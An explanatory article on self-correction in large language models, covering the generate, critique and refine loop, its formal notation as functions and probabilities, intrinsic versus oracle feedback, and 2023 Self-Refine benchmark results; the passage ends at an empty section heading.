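# Self-correction in large language models: the generate, critique and refine loop

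## What it means for a language model to correct itself

Self-correction in large language models is a procedure for improving an answer after a model has produced it. Researchers commonly describe it in terms of three roles: a generator writes a draft, a critic gives feedback on it, and a refiner uses the feedback to revise it. A single model may fill all three roles, and the cycle can run once or many times. Researchers have tried self-correction on computer programs, arithmetic, translation, factual questions and ordinary prose, with results ranging from large gains to answers worse than the first draft.

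### How a language model writes

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Its units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "your" and "that" rather less. To generate text, the system picks one token, appends it to the text so far, and runs the model again on the longer text. Picking at random according to the probabilities is known as sampling, and a setting called temperature governs how often the less probable tokens come up. The probability of a whole text is then a product, with one factor for each token w:

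P(w₁, …, w_N) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)

An autoregressive language model generates each token based only on the tokens before it, and it can't go back and change them. Diab (2026) writes in *Reviser* that once a token is out, "a mistake can only be followed by more text". The model can generate the words "that is wrong" and then a better line, but the bad line stays in the context and continues to influence what follows. Such a model therefore revises by generating a second text with the first still in its context.

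Other designs lift the restriction. A diffusion model for text starts from a fully masked sequence and fills it in over several passes. A later pass can replace a token from an earlier one, though *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) points out that each pass has to process the entire sequence again. Diab's small experimental model emits editing actions (insert, move the cursor, delete) instead of finished text. After training on examples of wrong tokens followed by their deletion, it deletes a repeated token it has just typed with a probability of 0.85 to 0.87, and a correct token with a probability of 0.01 to 0.04. It rarely catches a wrong word that looks plausible, so the ability to delete is not enough without a way to tell wrong words from right ones.

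### Training and prompting

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside its neural network, which are set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as instructions paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, each response gets a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The score may come from an automatic check, such as comparing a response with the known answer to a mathematics problem, or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

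A prompt is the text that a user or a program gives the model to continue. It does not change the model's weights, and Jurafsky and Martin note that whatever the model learns from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends. Self-correction usually consists only of further prompts, so the loop may turn a bad answer into a good one, but the same model may repeat the mistake in a later conversation. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats revision at answer time as a separate stage from the data collection and training that improve the model itself.

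### A small example

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, illustrate the loop with a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N. The first draft goes through the numbers one at a time, more or less like this:

```
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for k in range(1, n + 1):
        s = s + k
    return s
```

The feedback on it is that the code is slow, because it works by brute force, and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. The revised program uses the formula:

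```
def total(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

When N is a million, the draft performs a million additions, while the revision performs one addition, one multiplication and one division for any N. The same model wrote the draft, the comment and the revision, in response to three different prompts.

The draft program already returns the right sum, so "correction" covers improving a sound draft as well as repairing a faulty one. The critic needs a better idea to improve the program, whereas repairing a faulty answer first requires it to detect that there is a fault. A critic that looks for faults may also report one where there is none.

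### Intrinsic, external and oracle feedback

The term is loose in other ways too. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), observe that researchers apply it both to models that refine their responses unaided and to systems that consult tools or outside knowledge. Diab uses it for deleting a single token. The source of the feedback matters most for interpreting a result, and three cases need separate names.

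*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines *intrinsic self-correction* as a model revising its answer using only its own capabilities. The model has the task, the draft and its own judgement of the draft, but receives no new information from outside. *External feedback* comes from outside the generator, whether from a person, another model, a search engine, a calculator or a test run of a program. *Oracle feedback* is external feedback that draws on the correct answer. It needs a separate name because someone who already has the correct answer has little reason to ask a model for it.

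Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, an arithmetic problem that shows how the three can diverge. Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, and yogurts cost 5 dollars for 4. How much does he spend in 30 days? He needs 60 yogurts, or 15 lots of 4, so he spends 75 dollars, which was the model's first answer.

The researchers then tested the intrinsic version, prompting the model to review its correct answer and find problems with it, without any external feedback. The review wrongly flagged a mistake. It correctly calculated that a lot of 4 lasts two days and that the cost per day is 2.50 dollars, but then multiplied this daily cost by the number of lots, 15, to get 37.50 dollars. The final revision repeated this wrong figure.

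With external feedback, a short program might check the draft by computing 30 × 2 ÷ 4 × 5. The program returns 75, which matches the draft, so the model has no reason to change its answer. The choice of tool matters, because a calculator that only rechecked each line of arithmetic would also have passed the bad revision. The revision's arithmetic is correct (2.50 × 15 is 37.50), but it sets up the calculation wrongly, which the calculator would not detect.

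With oracle feedback, an experimenter compares the draft with the answer key and stops the loop if they match, so the model revises only wrong drafts. In another of the problems, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per friend, because a quarter of them will not come. Each bag costs 2 dollars. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent guests twice and answered 18 dollars, then on review corrected this to 12 bags and 24 dollars. An oracle loop would have allowed this revision but prevented the one in the earlier problem, where the draft was already correct.

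That asymmetry inflates measured gains. On GSM8K, the collection of school word problems from which both examples come, GPT-3.5's first answers were 75.9 percent accurate. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to decide when to stop, accuracy rose to 84.3 percent. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy was 74.7 percent after two rounds. Accuracy could not have fallen in the oracle condition, because the model never had to revise a right answer. Kamoi and colleagues class such set-ups as unrealistic for this sort of reason. They are still useful as experiments, as long as nobody treats the results as a forecast of performance in use. The intrinsic result does not necessarily apply to all models or tasks, and researchers still dispute how far intrinsic self-correction works. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues,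 2026) reports consistent gains for newer models where the answers are easy to check.

Researchers can also leave the intrinsic case by accident. Suppose the task is to write a text that uses every word on a list, but the first prompt does not make this clear. If the model is then prompted to identify missing words, the feedback prompt adds a requirement that the generator never had. The second draft may well be better, but a clearer first prompt might have produced the same improvement. Huang and colleagues found this flaw in one of the published tests. Kamoi and colleagues conclude more generally that a fair experiment starts from the best first answer the system can produce when given all the information that the later steps will use.

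### Where the loop came from

The idea is older than large language models. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2024) traces it to machine translation, where it is called automatic post-editing. A post-editing model, trained on human corrections or artificial data, corrects the output of a translation system. It is a refiner, often without a separate critic. Other fields also used parts of the loop. To turn questions into database queries, researchers ran partial queries and used the results as external feedback to guide the search for a complete one.

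A second line of work used feedback to change the model and not just the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several outputs of a model, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model acts as a critic, but training on its scores changes the generator's weights and so affects every later answer. In 2022, Bai and colleagues combined the two lines of work. They had a language model criticise and revise its own harmful responses according to a set of written principles, then fine-tuned it on the revisions.

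Most loops from 2022 and 2023 did not train a special post-editor, because researchers could prompt a model that followed instructions for a critique and then for a revision. Pan and colleagues list 38 methods for revising a finished output, nearly all from 2023. The critics in these methods include the generating model itself, specially trained models, program executors, search tools, logic solvers and several copies of a model debating one another.

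### Why the roles are worth separating

"Self-correction" covers so many arrangements that asking whether it works is a poor question. Pan and colleagues compare the generator, critic and refiner to a patient, a doctor and a treatment. The comparison fits in at least one respect, since a patient may fail to recover because the diagnosis was wrong or because it was right but the treatment was bad. Accuracy scores from before and after revision cannot distinguish these cases. If the score stays flat, the critic may have accepted every faulty draft, the refiner may have failed to act on good feedback, or the round may have spoiled as many answers as it repaired.

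In the yogurt problem, the error came from the critic, which reported a fault that did not exist. The refiner did what the feedback implied, so a refiner better at following feedback would also have produced 37.50. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed many studies and concluded that the bottleneck is generally in producing feedback.

Experimenters can use oracle feedback to fix one part of the loop and observe the others. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) collected the questions that each of eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, had answered wrongly. They showed each model its own faulty reasoning and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint that did not reveal the answer. The model then retried the question with the hint. On average, accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points. Even that figure is generous, because the models retried only questions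 they had answered wrongly and so could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

The models could see the correct answer when they wrote the hints, so the problem cannot be that they failed to detect a wrong draft. The researchers read some of the hints and found them too general, inconsistent or empty, which suggests that the critic was at fault. But the same small model also had to use the hint, and a weak refiner could fail to benefit from a good one. Settling this would require giving the same models hints from a more capable writer and seeing whether their answers improve.

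## Generator, critic and refiner written as functions

Giving the same models hints from a more capable writer would mean replacing the critic and leaving everything else in the loop alone. An experimenter can do that only if the critic is a part with definite inputs and outputs. Pan and colleagues define all three parts in this way in their survey, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024. They write each role as a function, a rule that takes certain inputs and returns an output:

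M: X → Y

C: X × Y → F

R: X × Y × F → Y

X is the set of possible tasks, Y the set of possible outputs and F the set of possible pieces of feedback. In summarisation, for instance, a member x of X is a passage and a member y of Y is a summary. The arrow points from what a function takes to what it returns, and × means that the function takes one member of each set. The generator, M: X → Y, takes only the task and returns an output. The critic, C: X × Y → F, takes the task and an output and returns feedback f. The refiner, R: X × Y × F → Y, takes the task, the output and the feedback and returns another output.

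The critic needs the task x because a text is rarely right or wrong by itself. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to N is correct if that was the task, but wrong if the task was to add their squares. Without x, the critic could find only faults visible in the draft alone, such as syntax errors. M and R both return members of Y, so the critic can examine a revised draft in the same way as the first.

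The program from the earlier example passes through the functions like this:

- x is the request for a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N.
- y₀ = M(x) is the program that goes through the numbers one at a time.
- f₀ = C(x, y₀) is the comment that this is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better.
- y₁ = R(x, y₀, f₀) is the program that uses the formula.

Suppose C can return only 0 or 1. If 1 means that the program returns the right sum, then C(x, y₀) = 1 and the slow program is kept. If 1 means that the program is both right and fast, then C(x, y₀) = 0, but the refiner has to find the formula without help from the critic. The definition doesn't specify what the critic measures, so it leaves open whether the draft counts as faulty.

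The survey compares M to a patient, C to a doctor, f to a diagnosis and R to a treatment. The comparison does not quite match the formulas, because R returns a revised text and leaves M, the model, unchanged. Pan and colleagues also count as refiners some methods that repair the model itself by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but these return a model instead of a text and would need a different formula.

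The survey also allows C to receive a partial output. If a solution to a mathematics problem takes ten steps, a critic that reads the first three can report an error before the model builds the other seven on it. The formal definition doesn't need to change, since the beginning of a text is itself a text and can belong to Y. But the critic now has to judge whether a right answer can still follow, instead of whether a finished answer is right.

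### From one pass to a loop

A subscript for the number of completed rounds turns the single pass into a loop:

y₀ = M(x)

fₜ = C(x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = R(x, yₜ, fₜ), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Each round calls the critic once and the refiner once. With the generator's first call, T rounds take 2T + 1 calls, or 2T + 2 if the critic also examines the last draft. Notation varies between papers. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), the draft is z, the feedback is c and the refiner is R with a subscript θ, the usual symbol for a model's weights. In *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) shorten the round to nₜ₊₁ = R(nₜ, p), where n is the state of the solution, p is the problem and R includes the critic.

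Substituting the second line of the loop into the third gives yₜ₊₁ = R(x, yₜ, C(x, yₜ)), so for a given task the next draft depends only on the current one. If C and R are deterministic, a draft that recurs once will keep recurring. The loop may settle on one draft, when R returns its input unchanged, or alternate between two. A wrong draft that the critic approves is as stable as a right one, so settling does not prove that the draft is correct. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* warns that a false assumption can survive several rounds while the wording around it improves, so changes to the text do not prove progress either.

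### Summing over possible drafts and feedback

Writing the generator as a function M(x) with a single value is a simplification, because language models usually sample their output and can produce different drafts for the same task. A fuller version replaces M(x) with a probability p_M(y₀ | x), the chance that the generator writes draft y₀ when given task x. It replaces the critic and refiner functions with probabilities too.

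Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, sum over the drafts that the generator might write. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, sum over the critiques that a given draft might receive. Putting the two sums together gives the probability of ending one round with y₁:

P(y₁ | x) = Σ over y₀ and f₀ of p_M(y₀ | x) × p_C(f₀ | x, y₀) × p_R(y₁ | x, y₀, f₀)

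Each term in the sum corresponds to one way of producing y₁, in which the generator writes a particular draft, the critic makes a particular comment, and the refiner responds with y₁. The sum covers every combination of draft and comment.

As an invented example, suppose the generator writes the slow program with probability 0.8 and the fast one with probability 0.2. If the critic gets the slow program, it suggests the formula with probability 0.6 and otherwise approves. The refiner follows that suggestion successfully with probability 0.9. If the critic gets the fast program, it approves with probability 0.9 and otherwise raises a groundless objection. The refiner responds to that objection by going back to the slow program half the time. Approved drafts stay unchanged.

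The loop can produce the fast program in three ways. The critic and refiner may improve a slow draft (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.432), the critic may approve a fast draft (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18), or a fast draft may stay fast after the critic wrongly objects to it (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01). The total probability is 0.622, up from 0.2 for the generator alone.

For T rounds, the product contains one critic factor and one refiner factor per round:

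P(y_T | x) = Σ over y₀, f₀, …, y_T₋₁, f_T₋₁ of p_M(y₀ | x) × Π p_C(fₜ | x, yₜ) × p_R(yₜ₊₁ | x, yₜ, fₜ)

Π means multiplying the factors for t = 0 up to T − 1. Nobody can compute this sum for real text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible drafts of 100 tokens. Welleck and colleagues therefore replace each sum with a single generated text, which is also what happens whenever someone runs the loop. Each run produces only one of the possible sequences of texts, so one good or bad revision is weak evidence about the loop as a whole.

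The sum is still a useful training target. Xie and colleagues train a critic to raise the expected success of the revised programs, without grading the critiques themselves. They sample several critiques of the same program, which may be faulty or already correct, have the generator revise the program once using each critique, and test the revisions. A critique earns credit when its revision does better than the group average. If all the revisions pass, or all fail, the critic learns nothing from that problem.

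Summing over the feedback, with the draft held fixed, gives the probability of y₁ given x and y₀. A model that rewrites drafts without a critic could have exactly the same probability, so an observer who compares only the drafts before and after cannot tell whether a critique was used. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) calls refinement with a critique conditional refinement, and refinement without one direct refinement.

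In most of their experiments, the corrector that Welleck and colleagues trained revises the generator's output directly, without a written critique. One problem is to find how many hours Jennifer spends grooming two dogs over 30 days, at 20 minutes per dog per day. The generator's program calculates 20 × 2 × 30 and returns 1,200, which is the number of minutes. The corrector adds a line that divides by 60, and the program returns 20. The corrector has in effect found a unit error, but an experimenter cannot read, check or replace the diagnosis unless it is written as a separate text, f.

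### History, stopping, selection and access

The three functions leave out some details needed to build the loop. For example, the refiner's formula includes only the latest draft and feedback, while many systems also keep the earlier ones. Madaan and colleagues first define their refiner without this history, then replace it with a version that receives every draft and comment so far. Their critic still receives only the task and the current draft. *SELF-REDRAFT* (2025), a method for writing code, divides the inputs between critic and refiner in the same way. With hₜ for the retained history, the refiner becomes R(x, yₜ, fₜ, hₜ).

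If a draft from round two reappears in round five, the history is longer, so even a deterministic refiner may now handle it differently. But the prompt grows with every round, and the rejected drafts stay in it.

The stopping rule is also missing. A fixed number of rounds is the simplest choice, but it gives a draft that was good from the start as many rounds as a hopeless one. *SELF-REDRAFT* stops when the critic outputs "pass" or the rounds run out, and the "pass" usually comes first. The critic's output therefore both guides the refiner and ends the loop, so if the critic passes a flawed draft, no later round can fix it.

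*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) treats deciding when to stop as a trade-off between quality and cost. In its measurements on three models, each round improves the output less than the one before, while the cost rises roughly linearly. Under those conditions, the best stopping rule is a threshold that stays the same from round to round. In the experiments, this rule consistently did better than a fixed number of rounds.

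A stopping rule can also use information that the feedback lacks. In the oracle experiment of Huang and colleagues, the answer key was used to decide when to stop the loop but never appeared in the feedback, so a description of the critic alone would leave out the role of the key.

The loop produces a series of drafts, and the system has to return one of them. Welleck and colleagues return the last draft, as does the basic algorithm of Madaan and colleagues. When the task is inventing acronyms, a revision may improve one quality and spoil another, so Madaan and colleagues have the model score each draft and use the scores to choose. *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) chooses between drafts in every round. Its model updates all parts of a draft in parallel and computes a number called the energy for each new candidate. The candidate replaces the current draft only if its energy is strictly lower.

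Keeping the highest-scoring draft so far guarantees that the score never gets worse, but the answer still can. If a plausible wrong draft scores higher than an awkward right one, the rule keeps the wrong one through every later round.

Finally, the functions list each role's inputs but do not specify what else the role may consult. A critic that works in the same conversation as the generator receives the draft and everything that led up to it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a fresh conversation would help. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had a model review them under different conditions. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are genuine. Averaged over the runs, review in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent, and a second review in the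 original session scored 21.7 percent. A single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, which was not statistically significantly different from the fresh session. These results are stronger evidence against repeating a review in the same conversation than for hiding the conversation from the critic.

If the critic uses an additional source k, its function is C(x, y, k), and a fair comparison depends on whether the generator could have used k too. Kamoi and colleagues contrast a search engine with a code interpreter. The generator could have used a search engine before writing anything, so a loop that searches only at the correction stage starts from an unnecessarily weak draft. A code interpreter cannot easily help until there is a program to run.

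### Verifiers, policies and control systems

Two works from 2026 fill in these missing parts with vocabularies of their own. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, study how models respond when the feedback is complete and correct. Their critic is a verifier, a program with fixed rules for one family of requirements, k:

V_k(x, yₜ) = (Jₜ, vₜ)

yₜ₊₁ ~ π_m(· | x, yₜ, vₜ, hₜ)

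Jₜ is 1 if the draft meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and vₜ is a report of all remaining violations. If a task requires 100 words and the draft has 112, Jₜ is 0 and the report includes an instruction to remove 12 words. The symbol ~ means that the model m draws its next draft at random from a probability distribution, π_m, called its policy. The dot stands for all the drafts the model could write.

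The notation separates Jₜ, which the loop uses to decide whether to stop, from vₜ, which the refiner uses to revise, whereas f combines them. The loop ends at the first draft with Jₜ = 1 or after a set number of revisions (eight in the main experiments), so it needs no further rule for choosing a draft. The history hₜ is an explicit input, so the researchers can vary it while holding the draft and the report fixed.

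Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, borrow from control theory, the study of systems that use measurements of their own output to correct it. In a heated room with a thermostat, the room and its heater are the plant, the thermometer is the sensor, the chosen temperature is the setpoint, and the controller decides when to heat. In *CyberCorrect* the language model is the plant, G. An error detector serves as the sensor and returns the type, severity and location of an error. The controller turns this diagnosis into a correction prompt uₜ, and the model revises:

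yₜ₊₁ = G(x, yₜ, uₜ)

One of their examples concerns a shop that takes 20 percent off a price and then 15 percent off the reduced price. The model adds the two and answers 35 percent. The sensor samples five solutions, of which three agree. It also collects the model's stated confidence in the second step, 35 out of 100, and a check of the logic, which fails. The severity is a weighted sum:

0.4 × (1 − 3/5) + 0.35 × (1 − 0.35) + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.64

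The controller then writes a prompt explaining that the second discount applies to the reduced price and asking the model to show the multiplication. The model calculates 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 and corrects its answer to 32 percent.

| Part of the loop | Three functions | Jiang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the draft | critic C | verifier V_k | sensor |
| Message to the refiner | fₜ | violation report vₜ | correction prompt uₜ, written by the controller |
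| Writes the revision | refiner R | policy π_m, also called the controller | plant G |
| History | none | hₜ | stored versions, for returning to an earlier draft |
| Stops when | not specified | Jₜ = 1, or the revisions run out | severity hardly changes, answers alternate, or three rounds have passed |

The two papers use "controller" differently. Jiang and colleagues use it for the model that revises the text. Wu and colleagues use it for the component that writes the instructions, and they call the revising model the plant. Their sensor and controller together perform the function of C, and splitting C this way helps distinguish a wrong diagnosis from a poor instruction based on a correct one.

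The analogy is weakest at the setpoint. A thermostat compares the room with a known temperature, but Wu and colleagues have no correct answer to compare a draft with. Their setpoint is an error-free output, and the sensor can only estimate the distance to it. They describe overshoot as a correction that spoils correct content, but they count it when the estimated severity rises by more than 0.1, so they miss any revision that replaces a right answer with a wrong one the sensor rates as less severe. Their convergence rule has a similar weakness, because the loop ends when severity stays at 0.6 for two rounds, just as it does when severity stays at zero.

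### Which methods are the loop proper

Pan and colleagues sort correction methods by when the feedback takes effect. Training-time correction changes the model's weights before anyone uses it. Generation-time correction steers an output while the model is still producing it. Post-hoc correction, which includes the loop, revises a finished output without changing the weights. More narrowly, a procedure counts here as the loop if a refiner writes new text for the same task from inputs that include an earlier draft and feedback on it.

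Suppose that the critic C returns "check again" for every task and every draft. C is still a function, and the refiner still receives the old draft when it writes the new one, so the arrangement has the form of the full loop. But the feedback contains no information about the draft, so the refiner has to find any error by itself, which makes the arrangement close to direct refinement.

A message with fixed wording can still reveal whether an answer was correct. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics problems with only a request to try again as feedback. They sent the request only after wrong answers and ended the exchange after a right one, so its arrival meant that the last answer was wrong. The researchers needed the answer key to know when to send it, which makes the request one bit of oracle feedback.

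A model can fail to use even that bit. Liu and colleagues found that after ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, one of their models gave the same wrong answer five times in a row in about 70 percent of its failures. They attribute this to training that concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.9, independently on each attempt, it will give that answer five times in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Training with the repeated message raised success over several attempts by up to 14 percent.

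**Ranking without rewriting.** In generate-then-rank, M writes several drafts independently, C scores each one, and the system returns the draft with the highest score. This method has a generator and a critic but no refiner, so it is not the full loop. Kamoi and colleagues exclude it from self-correction for this reason, along with self-consistency, which takes the most common answer among many samples. They treat both as baselines that a loop should beat. Pan and colleagues place ranking in the generation-time class, which is slightly odd because the critic scores finished drafts.

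Ranking can only return something that the generator has already written. If each draft is right with probability 0.3, five independent drafts include at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, and no critic can raise the chance of returning a right answer above that. A refiner can write an answer that was in none of the drafts. It can also ignore the previous draft and start again, which makes independent sampling a special case of revision. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that the best possible strategy with access to earlier attempts is at least as good as the best one without. An actual model may fall short of that strategy, however, and use its earlier attempts so poorly that independent drafts would work better.

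A critic can also score each step of a solution as the model produces it, so that a search algorithm can extend the promising partial solutions and drop the others. Pan and colleagues call this feedback-guided decoding, which is why their critic may read a partial output. In the shop problem, such a critic could reject the step that adds 20 and 15 before the model states a total. The critic must be able to judge unfinished text, which is difficult for a summary, for example, because an opening sentence that seems poor may make sense once the rest is written.

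Most of these methods choose among continuations and never rewrite anything, so they fall outside the loop. However, one method in the survey applies the complete loop to one sentence at a time. It checks each sentence against Wikipedia as soon as the model has written it, corrects the sentence if necessary, and puts the corrected version back before the model continues.

Reasoning models, which write out long trains of thought before they answer, are harder to divide into a generator, critic and refiner. Zhang and colleagues describe them as having learned during training how long to continue and when to stop. Such a model may propose a step, criticize it and replace it within a single generation. The critic is not a separate component that an experimenter could remove or replace, so the three functions describe only the text the model writes.

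**Refiners that change the weights.** A refiner that changes the model can be written as θ′ = R′(θ, x, y, f), where θ is the old weights and θ′ the new ones. It produces no revised text, so someone has to run the model again to get one. Pan and colleagues point out in the preprint that this training-time correction requires access to the weights, which the owners of many models do not give, and feedback that a training algorithm can use, such as a number. The method of Bai and colleagues combines both kinds of refiner. It first critiques and revises harmful responses, as in the generate, critique and refine loop, and then fine-tunes the model, which is training-time correction.

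Some newer systems refine solutions and train the model at the same time, on a single problem. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, give a model one hard problem, such as making a program for a graphics processor run faster. The model makes 512 attempts at each of 50 steps. Many attempts start from an earlier solution in a store of past results. Each attempt receives a score, and after each step the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights. The system returns the best-scoring solution. On one type of processor, its program ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. Starting from a scored earlier solution and writing a better one is the generate, critique and refine loop. Adjusting the weights is training, but it happens while the system is working on the answer, so it doesn't fit a classification that puts training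 before use.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that the division between training and use is becoming a range of timescales. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace that division with two questions: whether the system's state changes, and whether the improvement arrives while the system is still in use. A loop that leaves the model unchanged only uses more computation on the current answer. The graphics-processor system uses more computation and also changes its state. If a company stores user feedback and fine-tunes its model on it a month later, Niu and colleagues group that with ordinary training.

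Their notion of state includes external memory as well as weights, so it also covers systems like the one in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026). In that system, an evaluator comments on a model's draft using a marking scheme that the model does not see. The model stores the useful feedback in memory and reads it before starting the next task, so the generator's first draft is y₀ = M(x, memory). The aim is for this draft to need no revision.

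## One model in all three roles

In *Self-Refine*, the generator, the critic and the refiner are one model with three prompts. Madaan and colleagues call the prompts p_gen, p_fb and p_refine. With ‖ for joining texts end to end, the algorithm is:

1. y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)
2. fₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)
3. If stop(fₜ, t) holds, return yₜ.
4. Otherwise yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ f₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fₜ), and go back to line 2 with the new draft.

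The prompts consist mostly of worked examples. Those in p_gen pair a task with an output, those in p_fb add feedback on the output, and those in p_refine also add an improved version. The model performs each role by continuing the pattern in the examples, without being trained for that role.

Madaan and colleagues wrote the examples in p_fb to elicit specific, actionable feedback. Specific feedback points to particular phrases in the draft, and actionable feedback proposes a change that would probably improve it. The comment on the summing program does both, since it identifies the loop as the problem and proposes the formula. For conversation, the feedback scores a reply out of 3 on each of ten qualities, such as relevance and fluency, and gives a reason for each score. In one example, a reply to someone who enjoys table tennis scores 20 out of 30 overall, with a 1 for being informative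 because it contains nothing about how to play.

The stopping rule in line 3 depends on either the number of rounds or a signal in the feedback, such as a score. The main experiments allow at most four rounds. For the fourth revision, the prompt in line 4 contains four drafts and four sets of comments. This history is meant to keep the model from repeating earlier mistakes.

### Seven tasks in 2023

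Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on three OpenAI models of the time. Each cell below gives the first draft's score, then the score after refinement.

| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversal | preference of a model judge | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Dialogue | preference of a model judge | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
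| Code optimisation | % of programs made faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Code readability | % of variables with apt names | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Mathematics | % of problems solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| Acronyms | preference of a model judge | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Constrained generation | % coverage of required words | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

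GPT-4's preference score on dialogue rose from 25.4 to 74.6, the largest gain in the table. The two scores add up to 100 because the judge saw both replies and chose between them, picking the revised one about three times in four. If revision had made no difference, both scores would have been about 50. When people compared 100 pairs of GPT-4's replies, they preferred the revised reply in 54 percent of cases and the first in 16 percent, and had no preference in the rest.

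Sentiment reversal means rewriting a positive review as a negative one, or the reverse. When the task called for a negative review, a standard sentiment classifier rated 92 percent of GPT-3.5's first drafts and 93.6 percent of its refined drafts as negative. Nearly all the first drafts therefore already had the right sentiment. The much larger rise in preference probably reflects stronger and more vivid wording, such as "utterly terrible" in place of "disappointing".

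The constrained generation test asks for a sentence using 20 to 30 given words. Huang and colleagues found that the first prompt left this requirement unclear, so some of GPT-4's rise from 15.0 to 45.0 may come from the clearer wording of the feedback prompt.

Refinement also has to produce better results than generating more drafts. Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT write four independent drafts, and people preferred the refined output to all four.

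"Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" tests how much the feedback contributes by replacing it with a generic comment, such as a request to make the code more efficient, or leaving it out. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Unrevised drafts scored 11.4, so the zero seems to reflect a failure to do the task more than the value of feedback. The differences on the other tasks are smaller. In the same order, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 for code optimisation and 56.4, 54.0 and 48.0 for acronyms. On acronyms, revising without feedback improved on the first draft by 6.4 points, compared with 12.4 for generic feedback and 14.8 for specific feedback.

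Most of the improvement comes early. Averaged over the three models, the score for code optimisation rises from 22.0 to 27.0, 27.9 and 28.8 over three rounds, and the score for constrained generation rises from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7. Sentiment reversal improves more evenly, from 33.9 to 34.9, 36.1 and 36.8.

### Why mathematics barely moved

GPT-4's score on mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to a failure to detect errors. A wrong solution can look consistent from line to line, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of instances. ChatGPT solved 74.8 percent of the problems at the first attempt, so about 25 drafts in 100 were wrong. If it criticized only 6 drafts in 100, it missed the errors in at least 19 of those 25, even if every criticism was justified.

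Better error detection alone would not have been enough, though. In a further test, the models received oracle feedback on which answers were wrong and revised only those. ChatGPT's score rose from 74.8 to 76.2 and GPT-3.5's from 64.1 to 68.9, so ChatGPT corrected about one in eighteen of its wrong answers and GPT-3.5 about one in seven. A model told that its answer is wrong must still find the mistake and the right method. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed refinements from mathematics and code optimisation. The feedback misidentified the location of the error in 33 percent of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61 percent, while the refiner mishandled good feedback in only 6 percent.

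Some models are too weak to fill all three roles. Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, wrote usable drafts but could not reliably produce feedback in the required form. Even when given feedback, it often repeated its draft. With ChatGPT as critic and refiner, Vicuna's accuracy in mathematics rose from 24.2 to 40.5 percent, but ChatGPT scored far higher answering alone.

### What separates the roles when the weights are the same

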